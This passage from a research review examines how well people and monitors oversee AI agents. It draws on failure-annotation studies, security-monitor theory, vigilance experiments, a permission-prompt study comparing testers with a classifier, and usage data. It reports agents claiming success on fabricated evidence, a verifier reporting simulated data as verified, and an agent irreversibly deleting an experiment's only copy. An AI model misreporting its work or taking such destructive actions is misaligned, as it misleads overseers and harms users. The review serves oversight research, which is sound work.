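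Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence of delay. They studied 1,794 runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The 1,184 runs that failed had a median length of 27 steps. For each failed run, an AI model drafted the annotations, then two people read the whole record and decided on the final labels.

The decisive error came at a median of step 7. After about step 12, the agent never recovered correctly. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. The delay of nine or ten steps between the error and that sign does not follow from the definition, because Zhao and colleagues looked for the first visible sign and not the end of the run. The two annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 on the main labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, both saw the same AI draft,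 which may have increased their agreement.

#### Whether there is a single step to catch

Zhao and colleagues' annotators found a decisive error in every failed run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually.

The two studies used similar material. Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 runs, about three-quarters of them on Terminal-Bench and the rest on software repairs and biological data analysis. The disagreement probably comes from how the studies defined a mistake. Zhao and colleagues considered the whole run, including how it ended, when they identified the decisive error. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Two people independently looked for the first such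 step, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained one and 0.73 on where it was.

With hindsight, there is nearly always a step to blame. A person answering a permission prompt doesn't have hindsight, so Rahman and colleagues' definition is closer to her situation. If annotators with the whole record can't say which step was wrong when the agent took it, a per-step check has no definite step to block. However, these runs failed their tasks but didn't necessarily cause harm, and some of the agents may just have run out of time or ability.

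Mistakes within a run came in clusters. In software tasks, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time when the step before it was wrong, compared with 3.0% when the step before it was correct. Some of this gap may exist because hard tasks produce many mistakes throughout. Even so, a reviewer who samples steps and finds a mistake has good reason to read the steps around it. The mistakes she finds there may only be consequences of earlier ones, though. AI models classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as fresh errors, but only 39% of those in the last third.

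#### Whether the record contains the evidence

Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

This is encouraging for trajectory review, since someone who read the whole record could have found the same evidence. But Wang and colleagues annotated only failed runs, and Claude had been given that information. Successful runs may also contain many contradictions, since Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of them included at least one error that the agent recovered from. A reviewer who flagged every contradiction might therefore stop many runs that would have succeeded, and neither study measured how many.

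Claude also judged which safeguards could have helped with each fault. For 74% of the runs, it listed an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents had ignored, and for 33% it listed human review. The human reviewer in this scheme sees only a packet of effects and evidence, not the full record, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, so these percentages are an AI model's opinion about what would have helped.

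The end of a run often doesn't reveal that the run failed. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself. Some endings were also misleading. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, usually after the run could no longer be recovered.

#### Failure and harm

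All three studies are mainly about agents failing at tasks rather than doing damage. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, no action touched a shared or outside system. Rahman and colleagues came closer to measuring harm with an audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions, some in runs that passed their tests. Three-quarters of these actions were irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

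That deletion was a single action, so a per-step check could have prevented it if the reviewer had known no other copy existed. A simple keyword scan missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The audit relied on AI judges, who disagreed more about these cases than about anything else. The preprint also calls its findings on recovery provisional and has a placeholder where some of that analysis should go. It is good evidence that a passing run can hide serious damage, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

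### What a monitor with a memory can enforce

Keeping a record of the total is a good answer to the payments example, and it comes from computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed what a program can enforce by monitoring another program step by step and halting it just before a violation. Such a monitor can record everything that has happened so far, but it has no information about what the other program will do next or might have done instead.

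One of his examples is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It lets messages through until the program reads a file, and after that it halts the program at any attempt to send one. It can therefore allow one attempt to send a message and block an identical attempt later, which a check without memory cannot do.

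Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy is what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning roughly that some definite bad thing never happens. Three conditions have to hold:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that follows can repair it. If the sequence of steps *s* breaks the policy, so does *s* followed by anything else.
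- Any run that breaks the policy has already done so after some finite number of steps.

Budgets and many scope limits meet these conditions. A monitor that stores the month's total will block the twelfth payment, and one with a list of permitted folders will block access to any other folder. Basin (2012) notes that access rules that depend on a run's history also fall into this class. For these policies, memory removes the problem of identical views, even though the monitor still decides on one action at a time.

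The result also explains why separate limits on several agents can fail to enforce a joint limit. Schneider showed that monitors working side by side enforce the combination of their separate policies and nothing more. Three monitors that each hold one agent to $400 allow $1,200 in total. A company that wants a joint limit of $1,000 needs either a monitor that receives all three agents' payments or smaller limits for the separate agents.

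A monitor can't enforce even some safety properties, because halting the program wouldn't prevent the violation. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program halts, so the wait can still exceed the limit.

The shop's backup has the same problem. A rule that the agent must eventually turn the backup on again is not a safety property, because at any point during the run the agent might still do so. A rule that the backup may not be off for more than an hour is broken at a definite point, but halting the agent after 59 minutes leaves the backup off. The company could forbid pausing the backup altogether, but that would block a sensible action. Otherwise it needs a monitor that can itself turn the backup on.

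#### Harms that nobody specified

A monitor of this kind can enforce only policies that someone has written down, and even simple ones are hard to write. Schneider points out that the rule about messages works only if its definition of sending covers every way a message can leave the system. An agent with internet access could send an email, fill in a web form or post the information in a comment on a public page.

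With a list of permitted actions, nobody has to imagine every harmful one. Such a list would have stopped the agent from renaming its account, even if nobody had foreseen that. But people often use agents because they don't know in advance what a task will require. The shop's engineer did not know why the page was slow, so she could not have listed everything the agent would need to do.

Some policies also fail Schneider's first condition. Suppose an agent reads confidential sales figures and then writes a public report. Whether the report reveals anything about the figures depends partly on whether different figures would have led to a different report, and a reviewer can't determine that from the record of one run. The company can use a stricter rule, such as forbidding any public report after the agent has read the figures, but this also blocks reports that reveal nothing about them.

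The evidence so far suggests that keeping the whole history is also not enough without a precise rule. Zhao and colleagues gave an AI model the first part of a run and asked it to judge whether the run was already past recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but when it was given only the task's name, it caught 18.2% of the cases that were past recovery. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. The improvement was largest where the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3% to 22%, presumably because the model had not been given the requirement before.

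A person can recognise harm that no written rule describes, which is a good reason to have one review the run, but she also needs to know the run's history. At the 1,500th prompt, she may have to remember which file the agent read at the 40th. A prompt can show her a running total or a list of the systems the agent has changed, because its designers can predict that these will be worth tracking. They can't include a connection they didn't foresee. To find one, she has to go back through the record, so approving actions one at a time no longer saves her from reading the whole run.

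## Experiments: how well people catch faults in agents' work

Reading the whole record helps only if the reviewer notices a fault when she reaches it. Long before there were AI agents to review, psychologists studied this kind of noticing by asking people to watch simulated radar displays or search images of luggage. Like someone reviewing a competent agent, the participants spent nearly all their time looking at things that were fine.

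### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, British aircrews patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his first results in 1948.

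In Mackworth's test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer move the same distance every second round a blank white face. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements, and participants had to report each skip. According to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists have since found this decline, called the "vigilance decrement", in many other tasks. It is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

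A half-hour break fully restored performance. Warning participants to expect more skips during a supposed period of danger made no difference. Telephoning them after an hour to encourage them to try harder helped a good deal, but perhaps only because the call broke the monotony. Klein and Feltmate (*The vigilance decrement*, 2025) count the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Telling participants how well they were doing did help.

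Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines. Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to tell faults from normal events, called sensitivity, from her willingness to report one. Sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(share of faults caught) − *z*(share of normal events wrongly reported)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a reviewer starts the day catching 84% of faults and wrongly objecting to 16% of good actions. Those are positions of +1 and −1, so *d′* is 2. By the afternoon she catches only 50% of faults but wrongly objects to about 2% of good actions. Those are positions of 0 and −2, so *d′* is still 2. She can tell the two apart as well as before, but she now has to be surer before she objects. If she caught 50% and still objected to 16%, *d′* would have fallen to 1.

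Experimenters in the 1960s found both patterns, and Klein and Feltmate think the evidence for a loss of sensitivity is weaker than it once seemed. They also discuss a third possibility, hard to distinguish from the other two, that the observer has stopped looking for a while. The cause matters because a company that encourages reviewers to object more readily, and accepts more false alarms, can help a reluctant reviewer but not one who has stopped looking.

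Reviewing an agent differs from watching Mackworth's pointer because a skip is over in a second, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. Reviewing is also more complicated, and experiments with complicated displays have given mixed results. In several of them, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. A reviewer's performance might therefore stay fairly steady over a day, but she might still miss a lot from the start.

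### Faults that hardly ever occur

People are also more likely to miss a fault when such faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people searching for something rare, such as a knife in luggage, become "disturbingly" inaccurate. WBUR (2011) gives an example from one of Wolfe's talks, based on laboratory experiments. A typical searcher misses about four of the weapons when 20 of 40 X-rayed bags contain them, but eight or nine when the same 20 bags are among 1,000.

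The effect can be much larger for very rare items. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players were probably less familiar with the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference.

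When targets are rare, people searching for them typically miss a larger share and raise fewer false alarms. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) takes this to suggest that people become stricter about what counts as a target and stop searching sooner. Both changes are reasonable for someone who expects to find nothing.

The rarity of faults reduces the benefit of more reliable agents but doesn't cancel it. In Wolfe's example, weapons fall 25-fold, from 500 per thousand bags to 20, while missed weapons fall about 12-fold, from 100 per thousand bags to eight or nine. If reviewers behaved the same way, a more reliable agent would leave fewer undetected faults, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of the faults that remained.

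Reviewers may also monitor an agent less closely after it has worked reliably, a tendency researchers call "automation complacency". It differs from tiredness because a rested reviewer could still be complacent if the agent did well the day before. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that when machines take over routine work, the people who supervise them get less of the practice they need to step in when something goes wrong.

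### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

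Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
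| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance variation between testers can't explain such a low catch rate. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 11.6% to 15.8%. The same calculation gives 86.9% to 90.7% for the classifier, but that range is less reliable because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, the classifier's 1,053 decisions amount to far fewer separate tests.

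The testers would have added very little to the classifier, because they rarely caught what it missed. If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, the number caught would have risen from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so some commands were probably harder for both.

#### Willingness to refuse

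These percentages don't show how much better the classifier was at recognising danger. A tester who refused every prompt would have caught all the dangerous commands but finished no work. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment, so readers can't calculate *d′* for either.

A rough calculation suggests that the classifier was better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, and not merely stricter. Suppose the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, about the share of prompts that Claude Code's users refuse in ordinary use. Their *d′* would then be about 0.8. A classifier with the same *d′* would have to block about two-thirds of harmless commands to catch 89% of dangerous ones, which would make auto mode hardly usable. The calculation relies on an assumed refusal rate and on the bell curves of signal detection theory,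 but the gap is wide enough that moderate errors in either wouldn't change the conclusion.

#### The fall over a session

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

That looks like the decline in vigilance, or complacency after dozens of harmless prompts, but the comparison may be flawed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If the prompt appeared after a fixed time, people who clicked through quickly would have answered more prompts before reaching it. The late group would then contain more of these people and would do worse even if nobody's attention had faded. Randomly choosing the number of prompts before the dangerous one would remove most of this problem, as long as testers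 didn't drop out before reaching it.

Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers in each group. If only 100 had answered 50 or more prompts, a catch rate of 5% would have a confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. The top of that range is still below 17%, so the difference may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

#### Whether people would do better on their own computers

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or customer data of their own to lose. Someone who sees a command that would delete her own files has a stronger reason to stop. Paid testers may also have wanted to finish quickly. For both reasons, the 13.6% catch rate could be lower than that of an engineer working on her own project.

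Other features of the experiment made the job easier than real review. The command was dangerous on its face, so testers didn't need to remember anything from earlier in the run. Many harmful actions look ordinary without that history, as pausing the backup did in the online shop. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain the result. One dangerous command in 50 prompts is the same 2% rate as Wolfe's 20 weapons in 1,000 bags, but the testers missed more than eight in ten of the commands, while Wolfe's searchers missed about four in ten of the weapons. The searchers only had to find weapons, whereas the testers were trying to complete a coding task that the prompts interrupted. People who use coding agents are usually in the same position as the testers.

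Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it was promoting the classifier in the same post. Commenting the next day, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the post's separate claim about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. The finding that most testers approved a dangerous command is harder to attribute to bias than the comparison with the classifier, because it depends on a simple count, and an independent team could repeat it without Anthropic's classifier.

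### Judging a finished answer

A reviewer who returns to a finished run has more information than a single prompt provides. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how well people use that information, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps with screenshots.

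#### The price of a child's ticket

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as they might when using agents at work. The hardest was to calculate how much a family with two young children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

Some participants noticed a problem and still couldn't get the right answer, so this isn't a miss rate. The most common error gives a better idea of what they overlooked. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because they happened to be watching at the right moment and the other because the agent had asked them about it.

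Participants sometimes believed the agent's log even when better evidence was available. In the easiest task, ordering a pizza, only one of nine attempts went wrong. The participant had also asked for two side dishes, and according to the agent's log there were three items in the cart. The browser showed only two, but the participant had read the log and believed it.

#### A sensible plan with a wrong answer

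In the second study, participants judged answers from runs that had already ended. The researchers prepared three displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants could always open the full record as well.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
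|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each display had its own set of tasks, so easier tasks could explain some of the checklist's advantage. Participants spent more time on wrong answers and opened the full record more often with the checklist than with either of the other displays.

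Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, or was what they would have done themselves. The aquarium task shows why a reasonable process is a poor test of whether the answer is right. A careful person would look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent found the youth price on the aquarium's website or guessed it. A sensible plan is therefore good evidence that the agent understood the task, but weak evidence that it carried out each step correctly.

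The presence of evidence reassured people too. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed the kind of information needed to confirm it. Several didn't open all the screenshots when a claim had more than one. Hiding the agent's steps didn't solve this, because participants also used them to find errors. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required. Some also found the evidence hard to follow without the steps.

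#### A faster interface and the same misses

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the relevant places in the full record. Twelve new participants each judged some answers with this interface and others with a version of the original, with about five minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the individual results), with a small correction for small samples. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the original interface and 230 with the new one. Dividing the 41-second difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The researchers reported this as −0.65 because the time went down. By their convention, 0.2 is a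 small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The confidence interval for this result runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no improvement. Across all answers, the new interface cut the average time by only 12 seconds, from 233 to 221 (*g* = −0.29).

Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface, from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole gain came from two correct answers they had rejected with the original. The catch rate of 54% has a confidence interval of roughly 35% to 72%, so a larger study could still find a difference between the two interfaces.

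Confidence changed more. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who had accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 on average with the original interface and 4.8 with the new one. The effect size (*g*) was 0.85, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). With the new interface, participants were more confident on average when they missed an error (4.8) than when they caught one (4.2).

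The researchers suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task in the browser, which may have evened out the results between the two interfaces. They could do this only because the tasks were short.

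### Checks that could not have found the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what people did before they missed a fault in a coding agent's work. The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each completed six tasks in which the agent wrote a single function. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained a seeded fault that made an automatic check fail, and in two it contained a seeded fault that the check didn't detect, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had told participants that passing the check didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

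Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases where a participant missed a defect, they had done more than run the required check. They had trouble choosing a check that could reveal the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate what a member owed after charges, refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

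In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another 40, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of these, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't recognise what it meant. Participants recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a task-specific test.

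In the testing-time model, the hours needed grow with the number of claims to check, but someone can spend those hours and still run the wrong tests. More time would help a participant who stopped too early, but not necessarily one who had no idea that refunds might be the problem.

#### What confidence and time reveal

Participants rated their confidence in the finished code from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.3, compared with 4.1, in the first round). A second review limited to cases where reviewers said they were unsure would therefore have missed most of the faulty code.

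Time spent on the task separated the two groups better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so the figures don't show that another five minutes of checking would have been enough to catch the missed defects. Those who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of the time without typing, which fits with stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would succeed.

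People had some idea of when they had been careful. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught it. Comparing thoroughness ratings between people was much less useful. Finding a defect may also make people feel thorough, whatever they did to find it.

#### How quickly suspicion fades

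A visible failure seemed to make people more suspicious, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the automatic check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is consistent with complacency, and a single success may be enough to restore trust. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

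Telling people about their mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they were better at recognising what the results meant. Some of the improvement could have come from practice or from suspicion of the experiment. One participant said that failing a task had made him think there might be a trap in the questions.

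Mackworth's finding about feedback supports this, as do later experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals detected more when signals became rare. A company could apply this by planting faults in the work its reviewers see and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. The faults would have to resemble those the agent makes, or reviewers would learn to look for the wrong faults. Planting them also takes work, and the company would need to make sure none reached its customers.

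### From short sessions to long runs

All these experiments were short. Mackworth's longest sessions lasted two hours. Each Microsoft study took an hour, including the demonstration and the interview. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study reviewed one function at a time. Anthropic measured length in prompts, but answering 50 prompts at 20 seconds each would take about 17 minutes. Using these results to predict how well someone would review several days of an agent's work is extrapolation.

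The simplest extrapolation is alarming. Suppose a run of 2,000 actions contains three clearly dangerous commands, and a reviewer who approves actions one at a time catches each with a probability of 5%, the rate among testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts. The chance that she catches at least one of the three is

1 − 0.95³ = 0.14

or 14%, after 11 hours of work. At the 17% that testers managed early in a session, the chance would be 43%.

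However, nobody measured the catch rate at the 1,000th prompt. Vigilance usually falls more slowly after the first half hour, and a break can restore it. A reviewer who spread the work over several days might do much better than 5%. She might also do worse, if hundreds of harmless actions convinced her to trust the agent.

In a long run, a reviewer may also have to connect things she read hours or days apart. These experiments mostly didn't test that, because each fault was contained in one command, one answer or one function. On the other hand, most participants had little at stake. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that he would have checked more if the tasks had mattered. A professional who knows the system and is accountable for the result could catch more than these participants did.

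None of these experiments compared runs of different lengths. Anthropic's came closest, but only the number of prompts a tester had already answered varied, and the fault was always a single command. A direct test would plant the same fault in records of, say, 20, 200 and 2,000 actions and assign reviewers to them at random. It would also vary the distance between the fault and its symptom, and include runs without faults to measure false alarms.

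Such a test would take a lot of skilled work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 30%, the researchers would need about 93 reviewers for each record length. If each reviewer assigned the longest record took eight hours, that group alone would need 744 hours.

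## Observation: how people supervise agents in everyday use

Companies that sell agents have records of far more sessions than any experiment could include. Researchers can use these records to count how often people approve, interrupt or reject an agent's work, but they usually can't tell whether an approval was right, because nobody planted a known fault.

### How long agents run before a person steps in

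Anthropic found in its February 2026 usage study that the median Claude Code turn, the stretch between the agent starting and stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Very few turns ran unattended for a whole evening, as the shop agent did.

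The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so people's habits probably changed along with the models. Anthropic suggests that regular users came to trust the tool and gave it bigger tasks. The later dip may have come from newcomers, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Turn length is an imperfect measure of how much freedom an agent has, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

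A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted actions and words in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, the agent took about 10 actions and wrote 2,400 words in response to each user message, and it sometimes took over 100 actions. Reading 2,400 words at 250 words a minute would take nearly ten minutes. A few very long turns may raise the average word count, but even a fraction of it is a lot to read after every message.

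People made about 70% of the planning decisions in these sessions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. An AI model identified the decisions and judged who had made them, so the percentages are approximate. Users who knew more about the task, and so were better able to check the agent's work, also delegated more and had more output to check. A typical message from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice.

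The turn lengths and the later figures come only from interactive sessions, in which a user exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. Many of the longest runs are probably missing from both studies.

#### Agents with a limit of ten steps

Outside coding, developers often keep runs short on purpose. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Of the 60 people who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Because so few people answered, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 56% to 79%. They answered between July and October 2025, and many came from the researchers' own professional networks, so today's figure could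 be quite different.

Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had fixed the main sequence of work in advance. One agent that helped clinicians get approval from insurers always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. In another system, the agent recommended repairs to computer infrastructure and an engineer carried them out. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with automated checks.

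These limits kept review manageable but reduced what the agents could do. Teams told the researchers they preferred control because they couldn't otherwise make the agents reliable enough. They also often had no quick automatic way to check the work. The insurance team, for example, learned of some mistakes only when they led to financial losses or delayed approvals.

Longer tasks still seem to need people to step in. OpenAI said in September 2026 that over half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. An intervention could range from answering a question to correcting a serious mistake, so the figure is weak evidence of how closely people were watching. It also excludes failed tasks, some of which might have succeeded if somebody had intervened.

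### From approvals to interruptions

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%.

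Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when necessary rather than approving each action. This is plausible, because someone who approves every action can refuse the next prompt and has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And only people who kept using the product reach 750 sessions, so part of the difference may come from cautious users leaving early.

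Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions had nothing to do with a problem, such as when the user had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also applies to experienced users, they stepped in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many of the remaining turns contained a mistake they should have corrected.

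Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore simply mean that the agent needs less help. However, an AI model judged success by reading the session transcripts, so it could have missed faults that appeared only after a session ended.

Claude Code also paused to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent has a reason to be unsure. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder had no such reason, because its failed command printed no error.

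Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built on its models. Humans had some form of involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. But the researchers could examine only individual actions, so they would have missed any review of the finished work that happened elsewhere.

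The fall from 87% to 67% fits the arithmetic of permission prompts. Only 0.8% of actions in the same data appeared irreversible, but at that rate a run of 2,000 actions would include about 16 irreversible ones.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode. Anthropic suggests that many people are clicking through without reading, which may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it.

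Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 10, and also refuses 290 harmless commands because they would be slow or unhelpful, so she approves 97.0% of the prompts. A careless user refuses the same 290 harmless commands but only one of the dangerous ones, and approves 97.1%. To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which commands were dangerous, as they did in the experiment with paid testers.

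Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user might reject a harmless plan because she prefers a different approach. Still, users do push back when they have a say in the direction of the work.

A plan is also quicker to review than the actions that follow, but the agent writes it before it knows most of what it will encounter. The shop's agent might have planned to find the slow query and add an index, and the engineer would have approved both steps. It could have decided to pause the backup only later, when the backup disturbed its measurements.

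Users' settings are better evidence that people have stopped checking individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point either used this mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically approve certain shell commands. Many of these rules give the agent almost unlimited freedom, for example by letting it run any Python program.

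When no prompt appears, the user has nothing to review. Bypassing the checks can still be reasonable if the agent works on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, but Anthropic doesn't report how often this was the case. In an update of October 22, 2026, it said that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, so the change is spreading beyond coding.

### Harm in flagged sessions

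The August post also compares how often agents did harm under the two kinds of check. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model then rated how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database rated 7 out of 10 for severity.

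Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

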